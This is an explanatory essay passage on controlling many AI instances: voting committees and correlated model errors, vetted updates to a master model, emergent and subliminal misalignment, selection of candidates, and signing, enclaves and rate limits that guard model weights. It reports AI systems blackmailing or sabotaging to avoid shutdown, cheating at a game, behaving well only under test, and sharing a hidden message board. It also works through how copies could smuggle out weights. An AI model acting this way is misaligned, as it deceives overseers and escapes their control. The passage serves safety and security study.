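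Lamport adds in the note that signatures in an ordinary computer only have to withstand random faults, so they can be much simpler than cryptographic signatures. A committee of AI instances would need cryptographic signatures, because a drifted instance might forge a message deliberately.

These protocols ensure agreement, but not truth. Lamport and colleagues point out that a broken sensor may supply a meaningless value, and that their solution can only ensure that every processor uses the same one. Similarly, "loyal" only means that a general follows the rules for sending messages. An AI instance that has come to prefer profit to safety still counts as loyal if it relays every message accurately. If most of the committee has drifted the same way, the protocol will reliably carry out their decision.

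Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither choice could then be called bad. But an AI institution would convene a committee mainly for hard cases, where sound instances are most likely to split, so a few drifted instances could decide many of the cases that matter most.

### What a shared fault does to a vote

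Suppose five copies of an AI vote on each decision, and each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. Any three particular copies are all wrong with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. There are ten ways to choose three copies from five, so the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions.

A fault can also mislead every copy at once, such as a false statement in a document they all read. If this happens in 0.1% of decisions, the majority is wrong about once in 1,000 decisions, and adding copies can't lower that rate.

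| Copies | Wrong majority, independent errors only | Wrong majority, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared fault raises each copy's error rate only from 1% to 1.1%, so an operator who tested the copies one at a time would hardly notice it. The correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.09, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together. Even this weak correlation makes a vote among five copies a hundred times more likely to be wrong.

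*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that as a committee grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances make a typical member more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, this chance is 0.1%, the share of decisions in which the document misleads everyone. If a shared influence makes every member less accurate but still right more than half the time, adding members still improves the committee's accuracy, but more slowly.

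### Programs written separately

Engineers hoped to avoid shared software faults through N-version programming, in which separate people each write a version of a program from the same specification and a vote-counter takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

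The programs were individually reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Programs from different universities shared faults, so the shared faults did not come from one department's teaching.

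Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion was only that, for one fairly small program, voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts. A vote among all 27 versions of the program would in fact have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed on the same test.

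Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that versions of a program fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. Interest in N-version programming has nevertheless revived. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, the method's great drawback was that N versions cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made programs cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, though, its misconceptions may well appear in all of them.

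### How often language models err together

Researchers often convert correlation into an effective number of independent votes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many voters join. When errors are rare, it can make the harm from correlation look small. The five copies in the example count as 3.7 independent votes, but their majority is wrong a hundred times as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

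Copies of one model are poor checks on each other. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, errors in repeated answers from the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. Taking more than about eight answers brought little improvement. On one set of 30 competition problems, a majority vote among 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, compared with 70% for a vote among four different models giving one answer each.

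A vote among copies can be less accurate than a single copy. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the majority of three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while an ordinary single run scored 78.5%. The runs tended to misread a scene in the same way, for example by counting one person twice across two shots. Strong agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

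Letting a model reason at length may make its remaining errors harder to outvote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with a reasoning mode on and off while keeping the weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

Models from different developers are less alike, but their errors are still far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so errors may become more correlated as models improve.

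Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

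*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most extreme case, using daily advice on 24 large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three gave advice on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time. They were therefore nearly always right or wrong together, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The table compares this with the figures from Liu and Kohli.

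| Committee | Average error correlation | Limit on independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three models picking stocks | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| One model answering repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Different sizes of one model family | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Models from different developers | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.6 |

These studies measured wrong answers, and goal drift could be more or less correlated than those errors. The coding experiments described earlier suggest that drift can be very highly correlated among copies facing the same pressure, since GPT-5 mini had abandoned its rule in all ten runs by the ninth task.

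### Different briefings for each copy

Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing restarted judges differently. They also suggest having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then adopting the majority's answer. They claim only that this would eliminate drift that is effectively random.

Varying the briefings can make copies less likely to err together. Suppose a case involves ten arguments, one of which misleads any copy that hears it first. If five copies all get a briefing that opens with that argument, all five go wrong. If each copy gets the arguments in its own random order, each has a 10% chance of hearing that one first, and the chance that at least three do is 0.9%. But an argument that misleads copies wherever it appears would still mislead all five.

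*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which eight copies of gpt-oss-120b voted on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The copies solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs when they all had the same prompt, and 38 when two copies used each of four different strategies. That gap is within the normal variation between runs, but no mixture clearly beat the single prompt. The alternative strategies were mostly weaker, and random sampling already made the copies work differently. Reordering evidence may reduce accuracy less than imposing a worse method.

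Nitarach also argues, mistakenly, that the copies' errors had no correlation left to remove because every estimate of it was negative. The estimates leave out problems that all the copies got right or all got wrong, which is where shared errors would show. For the remaining problems, the formula gives −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of copies, regardless of how they voted.

### Approving plans

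Voting works only when there are few options. If five engineers each design a reactor, they will produce five designs, none with a majority. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore let one or a few AI systems write plans, and require a majority to approve any plan before the institution acts on it. Voters need only believe that a plan is safe, not that it is the best available. Finnveden and colleagues compare this with the military rule that two operators must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

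An institution could require more than a majority of copies to approve a plan. Suppose each of five copies wrongly approves 1% of dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, requiring unanimity instead of a majority cuts wrongful approvals from one in 100,000 dangerous plans to one in 10 billion, but also rejects 5% of sound plans. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models, shows that shared errors can change which threshold is best. In the example above, if a shared fault makes every copy approve one dangerous plan in 1,000, requiring unanimity barely reduces wrongful approvals and still rejects 5% of sound plans, so a simple majority is better.

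The systems that write the plans keep considerable power under this scheme, because a committee, like a supervisor, can miss a slight bias across many safe plans. Asking several recently reset planners for competing proposals would help, unless they all shared the bias.

An institution can also treat disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe railway controls near Gothenburg in which two programs ran side by side and the signals turned red if their results differed. A committee could stop when its vote is split and refer the decision to people or to a larger group. In Liu's tests, four different models gave the same answer to 85% of the problems in one mathematics set, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On graduate-level science questions, however, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time, so this alarm would miss many errors. The approach also works only when stopping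 is safe, as it usually is for a train but not for a ventilator.

### The price of diversity

A committee of different models has fewer errors in common, but each member has to be accurate enough to improve the vote. If a model that errs 1% of the time votes alongside two that err 10% of the time, the majority errs 1.2% of the time even if their errors are independent, which is worse than the best model alone.

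Majority votes among real models can also fail because the models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong tended to pick the same wrong option. An alternative is to use only the best model, but Liu notes that people rarely know in advance which one that is.

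Diversity has another drawback when the vote concerns goals. Models with different training may disagree because they value different things, and a majority of them could outvote the one model that still holds the founders' goal. Copies of a single master start with the same weights, so a dissent among them probably comes from context or chance and is a useful sign of possible drift. It therefore makes sense to give the deciding votes to copies of the master and let separately trained models raise objections that trigger a review. Those models might notice a flaw that all the copies share, but they couldn't impose their own values. Including them would give the custodian several different masters to guard and verify.

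## Adding what instances learn to the master

Resets and votes keep a population close to its master, but they add no knowledge to it. Suppose the instances prepare tax returns. When the tax law changes, every new instance starts with the old rules, learns the new ones from its context and loses them at its next reset. After ten years of changes, the master is nearly useless for the job.

The custodian could train the master on what the instances have learned. Every later instance would then know the new rules, but it would also inherit anything else the earlier ones picked up at work, such as a habit of guessing at missing receipts. This resembles pangenesis, Darwin's rejected theory of heredity, in which parents could pass on traits they acquired during their lives.

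### Four channels

What instances learn can reach the master as written lessons, training examples, a weight update that one team has already trained, or whole sets of weights that the custodian merges. The table gives the rough size of each for a model with 70 billion weights.

| Channel | What the custodian receives | Rough size | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written lessons | Notes in plain language | 10 kilobytes | Every word |
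| Curated training data | Selected examples of work | 10 megabytes | The examples, but not their effect on the weights |
| Fine-tuning | A trained change to the weights | 1 gigabyte | Mainly how the changed model behaves |
| Merging | Full weights from many instances | 140 gigabytes each | Mainly how the merged model behaves |

Written lessons are the safest option, because an operator can read and delete them. But they take up room in every session's context, and an instance can ignore them. Training data can teach skills that are hard to put into words.

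Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Engineers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each of the model's large tables of weights, trains two thin tables called an adapter, and adds their product to the large table. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, an adapter of rank 8, meaning its tables are 8 numbers wide, has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 67 million. An adapter is easy to store and remove, but people can't read it as they would a written note.

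### Averaging weights

To have anything to merge, an operator would first have to let instances train on the job. Engineers at Google developed a method for phones that could serve as a model, and McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, call it federated averaging. It works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones.
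2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, such as what its owner types.
3. Each phone returns the trained weights and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples, and sends out the result in the next round.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a network that performs badly. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the pair had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it did significantly better on the full set of training images than either network alone. Instances of a single master meet this condition because they all start from its weights. However, averaging makes every contributing instance a parent of the next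 master, if only by a small fraction.

McMahan and colleagues left aside the problem of phones that send corrupted updates. A single corrupted update can ruin a plain average. If nine instances propose raising a weight by 0.01 and a tenth proposes raising it by 1,000, the average rise is about 100. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse a remedy called the trimmed mean. For each weight, the server discards the largest and smallest values, a fraction β at each end, and averages the rest. With β at 10%, it would discard the 1,000 and one of the 0.01s, leaving an average of 0.01.

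This tolerates a faulty share of up to β, which can be anything below one half. As long as no more than a share β of the contributors are faulty, any faulty value that survives the trimming lies between two honest ones. It can still bias the result. Yin and colleagues show that, for a simple class of learning problems, no method can reduce the error below roughly

(α + 1/√m) ÷ √n

where α is the faulty share, m the number of machines and n the number of examples on each. With 100 machines and 10% of them faulty, the two terms in the bracket are equal. Adding machines shrinks only the second.

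The problem is worse for large models because the error of the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of weights, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a model with 70 billion weights, that square root is about 265,000. More elaborate methods avoid this growth, but they don't help if most of the contributors have picked up the same bad habit, because the instances without it are then the outliers.

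### A vetted update

Training data is probably the best compromise for most updates, since it can teach a skill and people can still inspect it. A careful update for the tax population might go as follows.

1. The custodian collects records of returns that the tax office has checked, noting which instance prepared each one and from which version of the master.
2. Staff remove clients' personal details, wrong answers and everything from instances that showed signs of drift.
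3. Engineers train a candidate on the remaining records, starting from the stored master and never from a working instance.
4. Testers put the same questions to the candidate and the old master. Some cover the new tax rules, some cover work that should not have changed, and some come from a set that the engineers have never seen.
5. People who had no part in the training decide whether to approve the candidate.
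6. The custodian gives it a small share of the work at first, then more.
7. The old master stays in storage in case the custodian has to go back.

Anthropic's routine for correcting faults in its models is similar in places. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how engineers form a hypothesis about the cause of a fault, test it (for example, by training with and without a suspect set of exercises), and look for a fix that also improves results on a test not used in training. They then apply the fix to a large training run and watch for side effects.

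Testers should also compare each candidate with the first master. If they compare each version only with the one before and overlook declines of less than half a percentage point, they can miss a total decline of nearly five points over ten updates. The custodian could also train every candidate from the first master, using all the data approved so far. This would take more computation each time, but the custodian could leave out any batch later found to be bad from the next training run.

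Most of the protection comes from filtering the records and testing the candidate. Experiments since 2025 have found serious gaps in both.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Suppose the filter lets through a few thousand returns in which an instance quietly claimed deductions that the client wasn't entitled to. Training on them could make the candidate cheat on taxes, and may also make it misbehave in unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code, for example asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never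 gave misaligned answers to those questions. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models they trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. They infer that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as the content. The misaligned models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a candidate like this could pass a test of refusals.

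A custodian's records would be mostly good, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that good examples can hide the misalignment caused by bad ones instead of preventing it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

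Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25% when it was instructed to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the code in its training, and still 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned after training on the requests for educational code, which had looked harmless, when the questions contained cues from that training. Testers of the tax candidate should therefore put some of their ethical questions in the form of a tax return.

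A population that does many kinds of work may be especially vulnerable to bad training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. The paper traces the effect to a few directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated subjects share. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Editing the weights after fine-tuning left the disposition in place, which is a good reason to intervene while training the candidate.

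Testers might also learn before training begins which answers to check most closely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity on the test questions how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. But the same data can affect two masters differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A custodian with a separate master for each trade would therefore have to vet an update separately for each master.

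A single misalignment score also leaves out how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) compared eight open-weight models after fine-tuning on each of 13 harmful datasets. The researchers used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out items on the subject of the training. Models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways. The researchers trained each model on each dataset only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, but testers would still do better with a score for each kind of behaviour than with a single overall score.

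### Traits hidden in ordinary data

In those experiments the training data contained something visibly wrong, which a better filter might have caught. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that has no apparent connection to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything but three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student is never given the instruction, but it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

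This teacher, like a drifted working instance, is an ordinary model with an unusual trait that comes from its context. The student is the same model without that context, like the master. A shared origin seems important. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Cloud and colleagues that if a student and teacher have the same base weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. The models in a population made from one master all have this shared origin.

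Traits more serious than a love of cats can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

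In both cases the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which ordinary work logs don't record. But a student trained only on the text of a teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved at counting letters from 27% to 60%.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their tests it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This doesn't contradict the proof that Egan and colleagues cite, which covers only the direction of one small training step, not whether the finished model will show the trait. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when it had none, close to the baseline of 9%. A custodian who retrains all the weights may therefore be safe. One who uses adapters could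 test under the wrong prompt, find no sign of the trait, and release a master that shows it under the standard prompt.

Researchers have tried several defences:

- **Rewriting the data** doesn't work if the same model does it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), faithful paraphrases by a biased teacher raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. A model from another family might remove the signal, though it could add faults of its own.
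- **Tracing the trait to particular examples** works only sometimes. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried three methods on three models. The best one sorted the data well for a Qwen model's preference for dogs and much less well for elephants, and they could not explain the difference.
- **Testing for the teacher's trait** can miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a similar trait sometimes passes to the student more strongly than the teacher's own.

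Egan and colleagues offer a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should appear in every change to about the same degree, while skills should vary from one dataset to the next. The method favours directions in which the average change is large and the variation small:

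û ∝ S⁻¹ × Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S measures how the changes scatter around that average, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. Moving the weights far along û exaggerates the trait until the model brings it up in unrelated conversations. In tests with animal preferences, the method identified the preferred animal, and removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

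The method assumes that the trait doesn't help with the work. Egan and colleagues consider this likely for the traits that are known to pass subliminally. It seems less likely for the habits a custodian would worry about most. For example, instances may start cutting corners to finish sooner because it helps with the work. The simplest precaution is to keep track of which instance produced each record and test that instance for drift before using its work.

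### Training on the test

When testers find a fault, the engineers will want to train it away. *Teaching Claude Why* shows how this can go wrong. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three such tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

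| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in its replies | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly eliminated the misbehaviour on the tests but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

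Training on the advice dataset gave the same test result with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the best result on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising what to do in the test. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. The experiments used two older kinds of Claude model, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in untested situations.

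A fault that training has suppressed may also come back. Weckbecker and colleagues note that safety training and "unlearning" tend to suppress a behaviour without removing the ability behind it, and that a small amount of hostile fine-tuning has repeatedly restored the behaviour. Discarding the candidate and removing the bad records is slower but leaves less of the fault to return.

### Choosing among candidates

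A custodian will usually train several candidates and promote the best one to master. This restores the selection term of the Price equation, which was zero with a single master. Every new instance is copied from the winning candidate, so any trait that raises a candidate's test score tends to spread.

Some of the increase in score is luck. Suppose the custodian tests 100 candidates, and their scores vary as much because of errors in the test as because of real differences in quality. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is then due to the errors. Testing the winner again on fresh questions would reveal this, as long as the custodian doesn't use those questions to choose the next winner.

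Hidden faults are a harder problem. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates, 100 have a fault that the tests detect and 10 have one that they don't. If the custodian discards the 100, then 10 of the remaining 900 are faulty, or 1.1%. If engineers instead retrain the 100 until they pass, and this fixes 80 but teaches the other 20 only to pass the tests, then 30 of the 1,000 are faulty, or 3%. Over 30 updates, the chance of promoting at least one faulty master is 28% with discarding and 60% with retraining.

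Imperfect tests can also favour traits that nobody meant to select. *The Selfish Machine* recalls Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a chosen trait, and unconscious selection, in which they change a breed unintentionally by keeping the animals they like. User ratings could easily cause unconscious selection, as the flattering version of GPT-4o shows. A candidate that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would also score highly.

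Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI that was already selfish, and understood how people were selecting it, would try to subvert the process, but they reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and responding. This is a fair answer to the claim that breeding must produce selfish AI, but it is less reassuring for a custodian, because emergent misalignment can appear after one round of fine-tuning, with no gradual build-up to notice.

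Even so, the case for deliberate breeding over open competition is strong. When AI systems compete to copy themselves, resisting shutdown is an advantage because a system that stays on can make more copies. Under a custodian, resistance is an advantage only if the testers miss it, since a candidate that shows it openly leaves no descendants. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that even feral dogs, whose ancestors people bred, are more likely to lick a person than to bite. Breeding for good behaviour might therefore help somewhat even after a system escapes.

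Breeding is also slower, and a custodian can reverse it. If the custodian replaces the master once a year, 100 rounds of selection take a century. Agents that copied themselves every hour would go through 100 rounds in just over four days, and no custodian would have a stored ancestor to restore.

Müller and colleagues warn, however, that usefulness and controllability conflict, which makes breeders more likely to make mistakes. A custodian under commercial pressure may promote the more capable of two candidates even though the other is easier to supervise. Such a mistake also spreads faster when every copy comes from the master than in open competition, where a bad variant starts out as one among many.

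## Signatures and hardware that enforce who may copy

Once the custodian has approved a new master, every server has to run that exact file, and nobody else should be able to start copies of it.

An error-correcting code repairs random damage but doesn't protect against deliberate edits, because anyone who changes a weight can write new check symbols to match.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Comparing a file's hash with one recorded earlier reveals any change to the file but can't undo it. Flipping one bit of a two-terabyte file changes about half the bits of its hash, much as one copying error would scramble a replicator's encrypted instructions. It is easy to construct a second file with the same ordinary checksum, but nobody knows a practical way to construct one with the same cryptographic hash.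 However, an intruder who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match, so the comparison won't reveal the change.

A digital signature protects the recorded hash. The custodian holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The custodian uses the secret key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one for a different hash requires the secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly this file, but not that approving it was wise.

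None of these techniques prevents copying, because a stolen copy of the master has the right hash and a valid signature. To prevent it, the custodian has to keep the weights secret or control hardware that blocks unapproved software. Current designs combine the two by encrypting the weights and giving the decryption key only to machines that can prove what software they are running.

### From the stored file to a running instance

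*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to sign a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a server could then load the model without exposing its weights. The server would load it into an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read.

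1. **Hash.** The custodian hashes every file that belongs to the model, including its settings as well as its weights, and lists the results. For very large files, the custodian can hash each portion separately, so that many processors share the work.
2. **Sign.** The custodian signs the list, encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key-release service.
3. **Start the machine.** A hardware root of trust, a chip component that holds keys of its own, anchors the checks. As the server starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the first start-up code to the program in the enclave, and the hardware records the hashes.
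4. **Attest.** The hardware signs this record, together with a new public key that the enclave has just generated, and the enclave sends both to the key-release service. This is called attestation.
5. **Release the key.** The service compares the record with the approved values. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's new public key, so that only that enclave can use it.
6. **Load.** The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory, checks them against the signed list and begins to serve requests.
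7. **Log.** The service records every release, so that investigators can trace any illicit use.

The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because a copy of it is useless without the key. Whoever sets the rules for releasing the key holds copy authority. But each time the key is released, a machine loads the weights and can then open thousands of sessions, so the approved software still has to limit how many instances the machine runs.

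Where the key-release service runs affects how easily an intruder could get the key. A cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the custodian's administrator account could change the rules to grant themselves the key. Running the service on the custodian's own machine removes that risk, but the custodian must build it securely and connect it to the servers over an outside network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe putting the service inside the enclave so that the key never leaves, although this is harder to engineer. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs to load the weights.

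Attestation proves which program started, but a program with the right hash could still contain a flaw that leaks the weights. The parties can audit its source code, compile it independently and check that they all get the same result, which rules out changes added during compilation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that an attacker could also chain approved operations that are harmless individually but leak secrets in combination.

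CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and checking the signature again just before loading the model into memory. It also describes signatures that link a model to its parent models or certify a test result. A custodian could use these to record each master's lineage, so that a server would reject any version that had not come through the approved update procedure.

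### Security levels for weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) set out five security levels for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should withstand, and the rules about copies become much stricter from one level to the next.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main rules about copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights where possible and log access |
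| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep a few central copies; several people must approve any new one |
| 4 | State-sponsored hackers | Use enclaves and limit outgoing data in hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network or in devices that can't output them |

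At level 3, no more than 20 people could copy the full weights, and a senior executive would have to be among those who approve each copy. These rules resemble those of the master-copy design, but apply to staff. At level 4, RAND recommends that engineers test the isolation by placing a program inside the protected area that tries to replicate itself and contact an outside server. This test suits the master-copy design well.

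Limits on outgoing data rely on the large size of the weights. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so smuggling out a one-terabyte file would take 285 years. But a thief can compress each weight to four bits and still have a useful model. A 70-billion-weight model would then take only ten years, so the limit has to be set according to the model's size.

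The limit also has to apply to the combined total across all accounts. RAND suggests that researchers might each get a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 such accounts. If all 50 conspired, they could take 50 gigabytes a month, enough to remove a four-bit version of a one-terabyte model in five months. It is far-fetched that 50 researchers would conspire, but less so that 50 copies of one AI model would, especially since METR found OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents sharing a message board.

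A public service has a different problem because it has to send out data. RAND's example for level 4 caps a site's yearly output at 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, this allows about 34,000 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each, assuming four bytes per token. That might be enough for a research laboratory, but not for a service with millions of users unless it ran a great many separate sites. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

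### What is in use and what is proposed

Signing is already routine in parts of the industry. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for it. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has used this format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes adding it to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. People who download a model can use these signatures to check that it is genuine, but the signatures don't limit how many copies they make.

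Encrypted weights and attested hardware have also reached the market. In mid-2024, RAND judged that enclaves on AI chips were not yet ready for production. NVIDIA has since published a blueprint for running a developer's private model on a customer's machines while the developer keeps control of the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the users of this technology. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI developer, the company's encrypted service runs models in enclaves and uses Intel's attestation service. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 AI chips.

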